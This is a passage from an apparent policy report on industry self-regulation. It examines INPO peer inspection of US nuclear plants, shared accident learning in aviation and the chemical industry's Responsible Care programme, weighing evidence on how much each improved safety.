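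Utilities created INPO without federal direction (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026), and the Kemeny Commission then named it as a body that could set standards and carry out independent evaluations. The utilities feared that an accident at any one plant would harm them all. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. Rees calls the arrangement that grew out of this fear "communitarian regulation" and considers its success surprising.

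Cooperation was easier because the utilities hardly competed. In 1979 most had a regional monopoly and sold power at regulated prices, so a utility lost no customers by showing another how it trained its operators. The cooperation was already established when about half of the country's reactors began selling into competitive markets two decades later, and it survived the change.

### How the policing works

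INPO has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive. Its teams, which include experienced people from other utilities, visit a plant, watch the staff work, and record each serious shortcoming and its causes as an "area for improvement". INPO then works with the plant to fix these shortcomings. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that this process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

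INPO has traditionally given each plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly conference, so the head of a weak utility faces peers who know that one bad plant could ruin them all. Between visits, INPO collects the same performance data from every station it oversees and sorts the stations into four levels of attention. Just under 70 percent are at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030.

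INPO also writes up accidents and near misses at individual plants and sends the reports to the others with recommendations. Its evaluators can then check whether a plant has acted on them. Nobody made such checks in the period between the Davis-Besse incident and the Three Mile Island accident.

Training is the one part of INPO's work tied directly to federal rules. The NRC requires operators to have adequate training programmes, and the industry took on accrediting them. Every six years, a panel of five members, three of them from outside the nuclear utilities, decides whether to renew a programme's accreditation. The NRC reviews the process each year.

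Members also have financial reasons to cooperate. Insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Better output lets members recover some of the cost of cooperating, since an INPO executive estimates that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, binds reactor owners by contract to help pay for one another's accidents. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

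This pool gives owners a strong reason to watch each other but a weak reason to watch themselves. Careful and careless owners contribute the same amount, and the company that caused the accident pays only about 1 percent of the pooled money for each reactor it owns. The prospect of losing its plant is a much stronger reason to be careful. Even so, the law leaves a gap between private and joint interests like the one in Gan's model, and peer inspection is one way to narrow it.

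A utility that ignores its peers in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) must still consider that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unlike INPO, can fine it or shut down its reactors.

### What happened to a utility that resisted

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, ignored its peers for three years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to the utility's board in January 1988. The utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

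INPO's evaluators found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and gave the plant the lowest grade. Pate wrote that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because the managers had been so defensive. In April 1986 he met the two top executives privately after operators mishandled control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar events had already occurred at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them.

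The NRC was losing patience too. In June 1986 it fined the utility $200,000 for a series of operator errors, and that November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO's evaluators had just returned to the plant, found some improvement, and raised its grade from 5 to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Witnesses in the utility's investigation alleged that almost every control-room operator had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. They also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

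The utility's managers kept resisting after the shutdown. They blamed bad operators at one plant, while INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities insisted that the problem began at headquarters. In September 1987 INPO again gave the plant its lowest grade. The next month the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the evidence from its investigation.

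Pate then took the matter to the board and later tried to have his letter published. In it he called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Austin resigned on 3 February 1988. That summer the NRC imposed its largest fine on a utility up to that time, and the plant was shut for about two years in all.

INPO saw the decline 27 months before the shutdown and was right about its cause. But private warnings from peers failed, as did warnings and a fine from the regulator. Pate's chronology contains no finding about sleeping operators before the NRC acted, and INPO had raised the plant's grade only months earlier. The utility gave in only after the NRC had stopped its income and INPO had bypassed its managers and gone to the board. Pressure from peers then helped change the company's leadership, which a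 shutdown order alone might not have done.

### What improved, and when

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO's early years. In the table, "significant events" are incidents that the NRC classed as serious, and "accident precursors" are events or faults that leave a plant measurably closer to core damage. The figures from 2000 onwards come from *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), an NRC staff paper.

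| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output produced | 1980 to 2000 | From 56% to 88% |
| Automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor | Early 1980s to 2010 | From about seven a year to none in most years |
| Significant events per reactor | 1985 to 1997 | From more than 2 a year to about 0.1 |
| Accident precursors | 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% |
| Emergency shutdowns | 2000–2004 to the 2020s | Down by about half |
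| Inspection findings above the lowest level of concern | 2000–2014 to 2015–2024 | Down about 70% |

Serious inspection findings fell partly because the NRC changed some thresholds for security findings, but King attributes much of the fall to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. The criteria for accident precursors have stayed much the same since 2000. Shutdowns rose slightly towards the end of the period.

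None of these figures measures the risk of a meltdown, which is what INPO's founders feared most. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence that the risk has fallen than it may seem. Large US reactors had run for a total of roughly 500 years before the accident and have run for more than 4,500 since. If the risk per year of operation had never changed, a single meltdown would still have had about a one in ten chance of happening in those first 500 years.

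### How much of this INPO caused

Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has always been a member of INPO, so researchers have no American plants outside it to use for comparison. Hausman's comparison of plants that utilities sold with plants they kept cannot be used to measure INPO's effect, because INPO inspected both groups.

After 1979 the NRC also ordered costly changes to equipment and control rooms, stationed inspectors permanently at the plants, and later set rules for maintenance. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and a new reactor usually has more unplanned shutdowns while its owner fixes early faults. King attributes the improvement since 2000 to modifications that made plants less vulnerable, additional safety equipment, fewer parts whose failure alone could stop a plant, and better maintenance. INPO may have contributed to some of these,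 especially maintenance, but the NRC and the owners contributed too.

The closure of weak plants explains much less. About a tenth of the country's reactors closed during the 1990s. For closures alone to have produced the fall in significant events, those reactors would have had to account for more than nine-tenths of the events in 1985, or about twenty a year each. King checked the period since 2000, when thirteen reactors closed and four started or restarted, and found that counting events per operating reactor gives essentially the same trends.

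A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the fleet. Camacho reports that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output in the model. Modelling can show that peer inspection could plausibly have had these effects, but it cannot replace a comparison with uninspected plants.

Regulators credit INPO with improving the industry. Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, told INPO's members in *Enhancing Performance in a Time of Change* (Jackson, 1996) that the agency knew how much INPO had done to improve performance. Nieh told Camacho that the present levels of safety are possible because of INPO. Regulators' opinions carry some weight because they see plants that outsiders never do. But Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections, which gives him a reason to rate INPO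 highly.

In the 1980s Japanese reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns than American ones, so a nuclear industry can become very reliable without a system of peer grading like INPO's. But the 2011 Fukushima accident showed that a good shutdown record is weak evidence of a low risk of catastrophe.

INPO probably sped up the improvement in everyday operation. It was set up to fix training, management and the sharing of lessons, and it had access that the NRC lacked. At Peach Bottom, it identified the problems early. Nobody has shown how much of the improvement INPO caused, and very little evidence exists about its effect on the rarest accidents.

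### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

Davis-Besse nearly had a serious accident of its own 25 years after its stuck valve. In March 2002, during repairs, workers found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was left at the bottom of the hole to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

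The industry already had the information it needed. The NRC had warned operators in 1988 that this acid could corrode steel, and French engineers had found cracks in the same type of fitting in 1991. In 2001 the NRC asked owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect the fittings by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop in spring. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency accepted a compromise date in February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the agency.

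The corrosion had been growing for years while INPO's evaluators and NRC inspectors visited the plant, and the plant's performance indicators had looked good. As in Rasmussen's account of drift, one layer of defence decayed while the plant kept running normally. Both groups were looking at much the same evidence, so having two sets of inspectors provided less protection than it seemed to. INPO responded by sending every member recommendations based on the case and publishing principles for a strong safety culture.

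The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators formed in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, extended peer review to the rest of the world. It had weaker powers than INPO. Its members worked under dozens of governments, reviews were voluntary and less frequent, and the results stayed confidential. The reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant and did not systematically examine whether its design could withstand an extreme flood or earthquake, or whether its staff could manage a meltdown.

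On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The cooling systems lost power and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had been a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) for over twenty years. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a wave of less than 6 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had put off building defences.

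TEPCO's peers also lacked a strong regulator behind them. A Japanese parliamentary commission found that the regulators had colluded with the companies they were supposed to supervise. INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom gained force when the NRC closed the plant, but a Japanese utility that ignored similar advice had much less to fear from its regulator.

The accident damaged the industry far beyond Japan. Camacho notes that it halted a nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States and led Germany to close all its reactors. WANO then made its reviews more frequent and extended them to design, emergency planning and severe accidents. INPO still supports WANO with staff and methods. Politics can disrupt the network, as when several utilities left WANO's Moscow centre for the one in Paris after Russia invaded Ukraine.

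### The start-ups

INPO's members used to be established utilities running large reactors of similar types. Dozens of companies now want to build reactors with new designs, many of them much smaller, and some of these companies have a different attitude to safety oversight. In April 2026 Camacho reported that several were reluctant to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for suppliers, which involves less scrutiny than membership as a plant operator.

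In July, TerraPower, whose 345-megawatt reactor is under construction in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join as an operating member. The table gives its position and those of other developers. For the companies in the pilot, it uses the answers they gave Camacho in April.

| Position in 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Operating member | TerraPower |
| In the supplier programme | Natura Resources, NuScale, X-energy, Westinghouse, Holtec and five others, besides TerraPower |
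| Hoped to join the supplier programme | Oklo |
| Called joining an INPO programme possible but made no commitment | Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy |
| Replied without saying whether they would join | Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy |
| Did not reply | Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics |

Most of the reluctant companies seem to be waiting rather than refusing. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with five, and many developers had no plant for it to inspect. But POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that reactors of five designs started a chain reaction between June and early November, so the lack of a plant will not be a reason to wait for much longer.

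Aalo's adviser said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and that INPO's methods would need to be adapted carefully. An industry consultant told Camacho that newcomers, who have not seen INPO's benefits for reliability, are likely to regard it as more red tape. Developers also want to protect their designs from rivals, a concern that utilities running similar reactors hardly had in 1979, and INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements to address it.

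Several of the reasons utilities have for belonging to INPO are also weaker for the start-ups. Companies that use either of the NRC's two traditional licensing routes must meet its training rule, and INPO has been discussing accreditation with them. The Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorises reactors in the pilot programme, and INPO has not yet settled its role there. The Price-Anderson pool excludes reactors of less than 100 megawatts, including many of the smallest designs. Their owners would not have to pay for an accident elsewhere, though the public might still blame them for it. TerraPower's reactor is large enough for the pool and is going through NRC licensing, so the company has more of the traditional reasons to join INPO.

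### A smaller power in reserve

The NRC is reducing its own inspections at the same time. Changes it approved on 25 March 2026, together with others made or planned, would cut routine inspection by 38 percent, from 2,012 hours a year to roughly 1,250 at a typical site with two reactors. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of improving performance and says that two inspectors will remain at each plant. Plant operators will also take over from the NRC in running the mock attacks that test their security, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

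These cuts apply to existing plants, all of which belong to INPO. The data show that those plants have improved, but they did so under both kinds of inspection, so their record is not evidence of how well either would work if the other became much weaker. The National Commission on the oil spill had warned that self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it.

The start-ups have no such record, and the NRC is still deciding how closely to inspect them, including whether they need resident inspectors. If the NRC oversees them lightly because the industry polices itself, and they stay out of INPO because federal oversight is light or undecided, neither body will watch them as closely as it watched the older plants.

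The inspection cuts are part of a much larger revision of 47 regulations. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress asked the NRC what decline in performance would make it restore a requirement it had removed. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, trace much of the pressure for faster approval to AI companies, which want electricity for their data centres and have invested in some reactor developers. They argue that this could compromise both the regulator's independence and the developers' readiness to run a plant.

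If some start-ups run reactors outside INPO for several years, researchers will at last have American plants to compare with those of INPO's members. The comparison will be rough because the start-ups' reactors also differ in size, fuel and cooling, and because a few small plants may run for a long time without providing much evidence about the risk of a serious accident.

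## Shared accident learning and common rules in aviation

Aviation is a good test of whether companies can keep coordinating on safety while they compete. American nuclear utilities hardly competed when they began inspecting one another, but airlines compete for the same passengers, and Boeing and Airbus compete for the same orders. These companies still exchange records of their own mistakes, and regulators can order every operator of an aircraft model to make the same repair.

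### From a near miss to a fleet-wide fix

In October 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared information about the incident only within the company. That December, the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

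Investigators call this type of accident controlled flight into terrain, because the crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warned pilots when the ground was getting close. The device measured height straight down, so it gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, about 12 seconds after its warning began, and 159 people died. A better device, the terrain awareness and warning system, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map to detect high ground ahead.

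In 1997 a joint team from government and industry began reconstructing ten terrain crashes from investigators' reports in several countries. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst, describes the work in AeroSafety World (2007). The team listed 106 possible remedies, which a second team reduced to eight projects. The FAA required US airlines to fit a new terrain warning system by March 2005. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system had ever had such a crash.

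The new terrain warning system sometimes sounded when an aircraft was in no danger, so pilots took it less seriously. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how analysts learned of this from voluntary reports and worked out what caused the false alerts. The industry then adopted two further measures, and pilots reported fewer false alerts. Distrust of the system could be deadly. In 2012 the captain of a Sukhoi airliner on a demonstration flight in Indonesia switched off the terrain warning, apparently believing that the map was wrong. The aircraft hit a mountain and all 45 people aboard died.

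### Investigating accidents and ordering repairs

Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation, sets common rules for accident investigations. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send a representative. A manufacturer's home country can therefore obtain evidence from crashes almost anywhere. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and courts deal with blame separately. Investigators should publish a final report within a year if they can.

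Many countries fall short of these rules. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026) found that only 63 percent of investigations from 2019 to 2023 met them, ranging from 19 percent in Africa to 81 percent in a group of former Soviet states. But airlines in those former Soviet states had 2.26 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with 0.18 in North Asia, where 67 percent of investigations met the rules. Airlines can learn from investigations in other countries, so a country that neglects its own investigations can free ride on those done elsewhere.

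Investigators can usually only recommend changes. In the United States, the independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect an aircraft, repair it or stop flying it. In November 2025 an engine and its mounting tore away from an MD-11 freighter during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and the aircraft crashed. Four days later the FAA grounded all American MD-11s until their owners had inspected them, and it soon extended the order to the older DC-10, which has a similar mounting.

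UPS and FedEx, which compete for the same freight, had both suspended their MD-11 flights on Boeing's advice the day before the order. The order meant that neither could gain business by resuming early. In 2011, years before the crash, Boeing had told operators that a bearing in the mounting had failed on three other aircraft, but it had judged that this would not make a flight unsafe. The companies did not treat the information as urgent.

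### Why people report their own mistakes

Fatal accidents are too rare to reveal every hazard, so the industry also collects reports of minor incidents. After the TWA crash, the FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. NASA (2021) describes its role as an "honest-broker", separate from the employer and the regulator.

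Two analysts at NASA read each report within five working days. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can deal with it. They may telephone the reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and eventually destroy the original report. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA has no power to order changes, but after one alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X".

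The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the limits of the immunity. The agency does not use the reports to punish anyone, except when they concern crimes or accidents. When it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime, an accident or evidence of incompetence, and must be the person's first in five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report honest mistakes quickly, but the policy does not protect them if they were reckless.

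These reports are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. The FAA warns that many go unreported, that some people report mainly to reduce their own blame, and that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft drops in turbulence. Flight recorders give a more objective record. Since about 2007, airlines have pooled recorder data and staff reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. By 2018 it had 46 member airlines, and its data came from operators of 99 percent of US commercial airline flights.

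Airlines have their own reasons to share safety information. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in which 841 people died, and Matthews says this caused a crisis of public confidence in air travel as a whole. A crash might send some passengers to a rival airline, but that rival probably flies similar aircraft into the same airports, so the same fault could kill its passengers too. Airlines also rarely compete openly on safety, so explaining how they prevented an accident reveals little of commercial value.

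This reasoning is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bozin recounts in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* that the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety group in January 1997. That was a month before a White House commission called for such a partnership, but the commission had been at work since August 1996, and the industry may have wanted to act before the government did.

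### How the industry chooses what to fix

That year, two national commissions recommended that the United States cut its accident rate by 80 percent by 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. The industry's group expanded to include the FAA, NASA, the military and more unions, and became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its members choose priorities by consensus. They keep one another's remarks confidential and do not share sensitive data without the owner's consent.

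The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) first ranks types of accident by the total deaths they cause, measured in full planeloads. An accident that kills half the people aboard counts as 0.5, whatever the size of the aircraft. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 US accidents, which add up to 13.9 planeloads. Failures of equipment other than engines ranked first, followed by loss of control in flight and collisions with terrain.

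For each important type of accident, a team of experts reconstructs accidents step by step, lists what went wrong, and scores possible remedies by how likely they would have been to prevent each accident. The team on loss of control produced 292 possible remedies. A second team then discards those that are impractical, too expensive, too slow or unacceptable to the public, and writes a plan that sets out who must do what and by when. A permanent group of analysts ranks the remaining projects and tracks how many airlines have adopted them.

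In an invented example, one accident killed everyone aboard and another killed half, for a total of 1.5 planeloads. If a warning device would have had an 80 percent chance of preventing the first accident and no effect on the second, it would remove 0.8 planeloads, or 53 percent of the risk. If only half the fleet has the device so far, the analysts would credit it with removing about 27 percent of the risk.

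By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated that its plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce their accident costs by at least $670 million a year. Airlines adopt the measures voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether they have considered the risks that CAST identifies and can watch an airline more closely if it has not. Peer inspection of nuclear plants is likewise a voluntary arrangement backed by a regulator.

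### What brought the accident rate down

The FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, slightly more than the target. It credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Matthews gives a smaller reduction, 73 percent by late 2007. That estimate comes from CAST's method of scoring remedies and tracking their adoption, so it depends on experts' judgements of what would have prevented past accidents. Neither figure isolates the effect of sharing information.

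Flying was also becoming safer long before CAST existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the worldwide risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has roughly halved every ten years for five decades. The table gives the Flight Safety Foundation's published figures, which include deaths from deliberate attacks.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death | Fall in risk from the previous period |
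|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 53% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 42% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 52% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 66% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 42% |

If the American risk would have halved between 1998 and 2008 without CAST, the 83 percent fall left it at about a third of what it would otherwise have been. That would be a large effect, but the choice of dates makes it look larger. The period began soon after a bad run of accidents and ended just before a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people. Fatal accidents are so rare that moving the end of the period by a few months can change the result considerably.

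Most of CAST's recommendations were for technology, training or better procedures, so it makes little sense to credit a percentage of the improvement to sharing instead of to these measures. The terrain warning system prevented crashes because engineers had invented it and the FAA had required airlines to install it. Pooled accident reports helped the industry see how much the system mattered, and pooled incident data exposed its false alerts. Certification contributed separately by catching faults before aircraft entered service. For example, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a software standard that requires manufacturers to document their work throughout development so that regulators can audit it.

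*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups have been key to improving safety in aviation. The history of terrain warnings supports a more modest claim, that such groups help the industry choose the right measures and adopt them sooner. A simple comparison of airlines' accident rates cannot show how much sooner. Airlines that IATA has audited had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for others, but the others mostly fly turboprops, which have about four times the accident rate of jets.

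Worldwide, IATA counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with one for every 3.5 million from 2012 to 2016. Its figures for 2025 were worse than the recent average, with eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights and 394 deaths on board. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, reports four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024. ICAO covers only scheduled flights, while IATA also includes other commercial flights.

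Progress appears to have slowed. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) reports fatality risk, which, like CAST's measure, counts the share of people aboard who die. The five-year average fell from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and was still 0.12 in 2025. North America's annual figure rose from zero in 2024 to 0.21 in 2025 because two aircraft, the MD-11 at Louisville and an airliner near Washington, crashed without survivors in about 9.5 million flights.

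### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. For almost 16 years before, no US passenger airliner had crashed with more than one death. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) describes the collision as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

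The helicopter was following a route the FAA had placed beneath the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter flying along the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told Congress that there was already considerable evidence of the danger. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 showed 348 occasions when the two came within 500 feet of each other.

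The FAA also had software that automatically flagged 874 risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The agency's reviewers looked mainly for broken rules and classed none of the encounters as a near collision. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013, and recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors did not act. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its specifications reserved such marks for hazards on the ground.

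Data sharing had gaps. The army did not take part in ASIAS, and its pilots hardly used its own reporting system. PSA, the airline involved, took part but had no access to the radar data. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. Nobody had agreed on a standard definition of "too close", which made it hard to compare airports or track the risk over time.

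But the FAA had enough information to act without any of these improvements. Unlike the airlines, the air traffic organisation was part of the FAA, so the agency was judging complaints about its own operation. Its internal oversight office did not solve this problem. Controllers told investigators they were comfortable filing confidential reports, but the protection that helped people report incidents did little to make managers respond. Some other staff feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would talk only after retiring.

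The FAA restricted flights near the airport immediately after the collision. In March, it removed the dangerous section of the route, three days after the NTSB urged it to ban helicopters there while that runway was in use. According to Commercial UAV News, the industry and government have since brought CAST and several other safety teams under a single US Aviation Safety Team. This could help connect groups that share the same airspace, but wider membership would not by itself make the FAA act on its own controllers' warnings.

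### What makes shared learning possible

Aviation can learn from small incidents because it has many of them. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, while IATA counted 42 accidents worldwide that year. Many incidents resemble the early stages of an accident that someone stopped, so analysts can find a weakness before anyone dies. An industry with no such incidents before its disasters would have much less to learn from.

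Dozens of airlines also fly the same few models with similar recorders, so a discovery at one company often applies directly to the others. The FAA could extend its MD-11 order to the DC-10 because the two aircraft shared a design. Sharing also spreads the benefit beyond the companies that did the work. By 2007, China had committed to 27 of CAST's measures, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas had received training based on CAST's work on landing accidents.

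Stable designs give the industry time to use what it learns. CAST chose its early projects by studying accidents from 1987 to 1996, which made sense only because aircraft in 2007 could still fail in much the same ways. Three decades passed between the TWA crash and the deadline for fitting modern terrain warnings. Past incidents are a weaker guide when a design changes, as it did with the Comet's pressurised cabin and the 737 MAX's new software.

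Finally, someone must be able to ground aircraft while the danger is still uncertain. Reporting systems cannot do this, and competing airlines may be reluctant to ground their own fleets. A regulator can order all of them to stop flying, but it must be willing to do so before a crash as well as after one.

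## Industries where coordination failed

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's best-known attempt to regulate itself, was not backed by any power like the FAA's to ground an aircraft that its maker considers safe. For about fifteen years, the program did not even require independent audits of whether members were keeping their commitments.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Apart from people who lived near a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies, so no company could restore its reputation alone.

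The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to take part. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The codes specified procedures but set no targets, so a company could use less paper in its offices and meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and King and Lenox found that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

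King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by using the toxic emissions that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but members started out dirtier than non-members and improved more slowly. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

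When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Non-members may also have improved faster because the programme drew critics' attention to them, in which case the comparison understates the programme's benefit. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner than they would otherwise have been.

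King and Lenox blame opportunism. Dirty companies had the most to gain from Responsible Care's good name, and once they had joined, outsiders found it harder to tell them from clean ones. Barnett and King found that one firm's accidents did less harm to the others after the programme began, which fits this explanation. Responsible Care seems to have protected the industry's reputation, but an association can do that either by improving its members' plants or by changing only what people think of them.

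A simple comparison could still mislead if companies joined because they expected trouble cutting their pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) dealt with this partly by looking at each firm's other plants. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey, for example, might persuade its owner to join but would not directly change emissions from the owner's plant in Louisiana. The paper estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent between 1988 and 2001. Plants were cutting their pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions. The size of this effect is uncertain, since an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found an increase in only some of its calculations. Neither version found that members polluted less on average.

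### Fewer accidents, perhaps

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety. They counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of such an accident by 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

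In the raw data, however, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit depends entirely on a statistical estimate that members' plants were unusually dangerous and would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme. The equivalent estimate for a narrower group of accidents, mainly fires, explosions, leaks and breaches of related safety rules, is 6.70. A subset of accidents cannot be more common than all accidents, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care may well have prevented some accidents in its early years, but probably far fewer than the headline figure.

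Finger and Gamper-Rabindran sensibly explain why safety might improve while pollution did not. Avoiding accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and much of the work is getting senior managers' attention. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding equipment, and the law did not limit many of the chemicals involved, so a company that cut them might gain nothing. Peer pressure may be enough to get companies to make changes that are already in their financial interest.

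### What outside certification changed

Doubts about the programme led to outside checks on its members. In 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 plants run by members with nine questions about policies that members had promised to make public, and only about one in ten answered them all. The association approved outside certification in 2002, and *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the industry cited this in reply to King and Lenox's findings. From 2005 every member had to hire an independent auditor and renew its certificate every three years.

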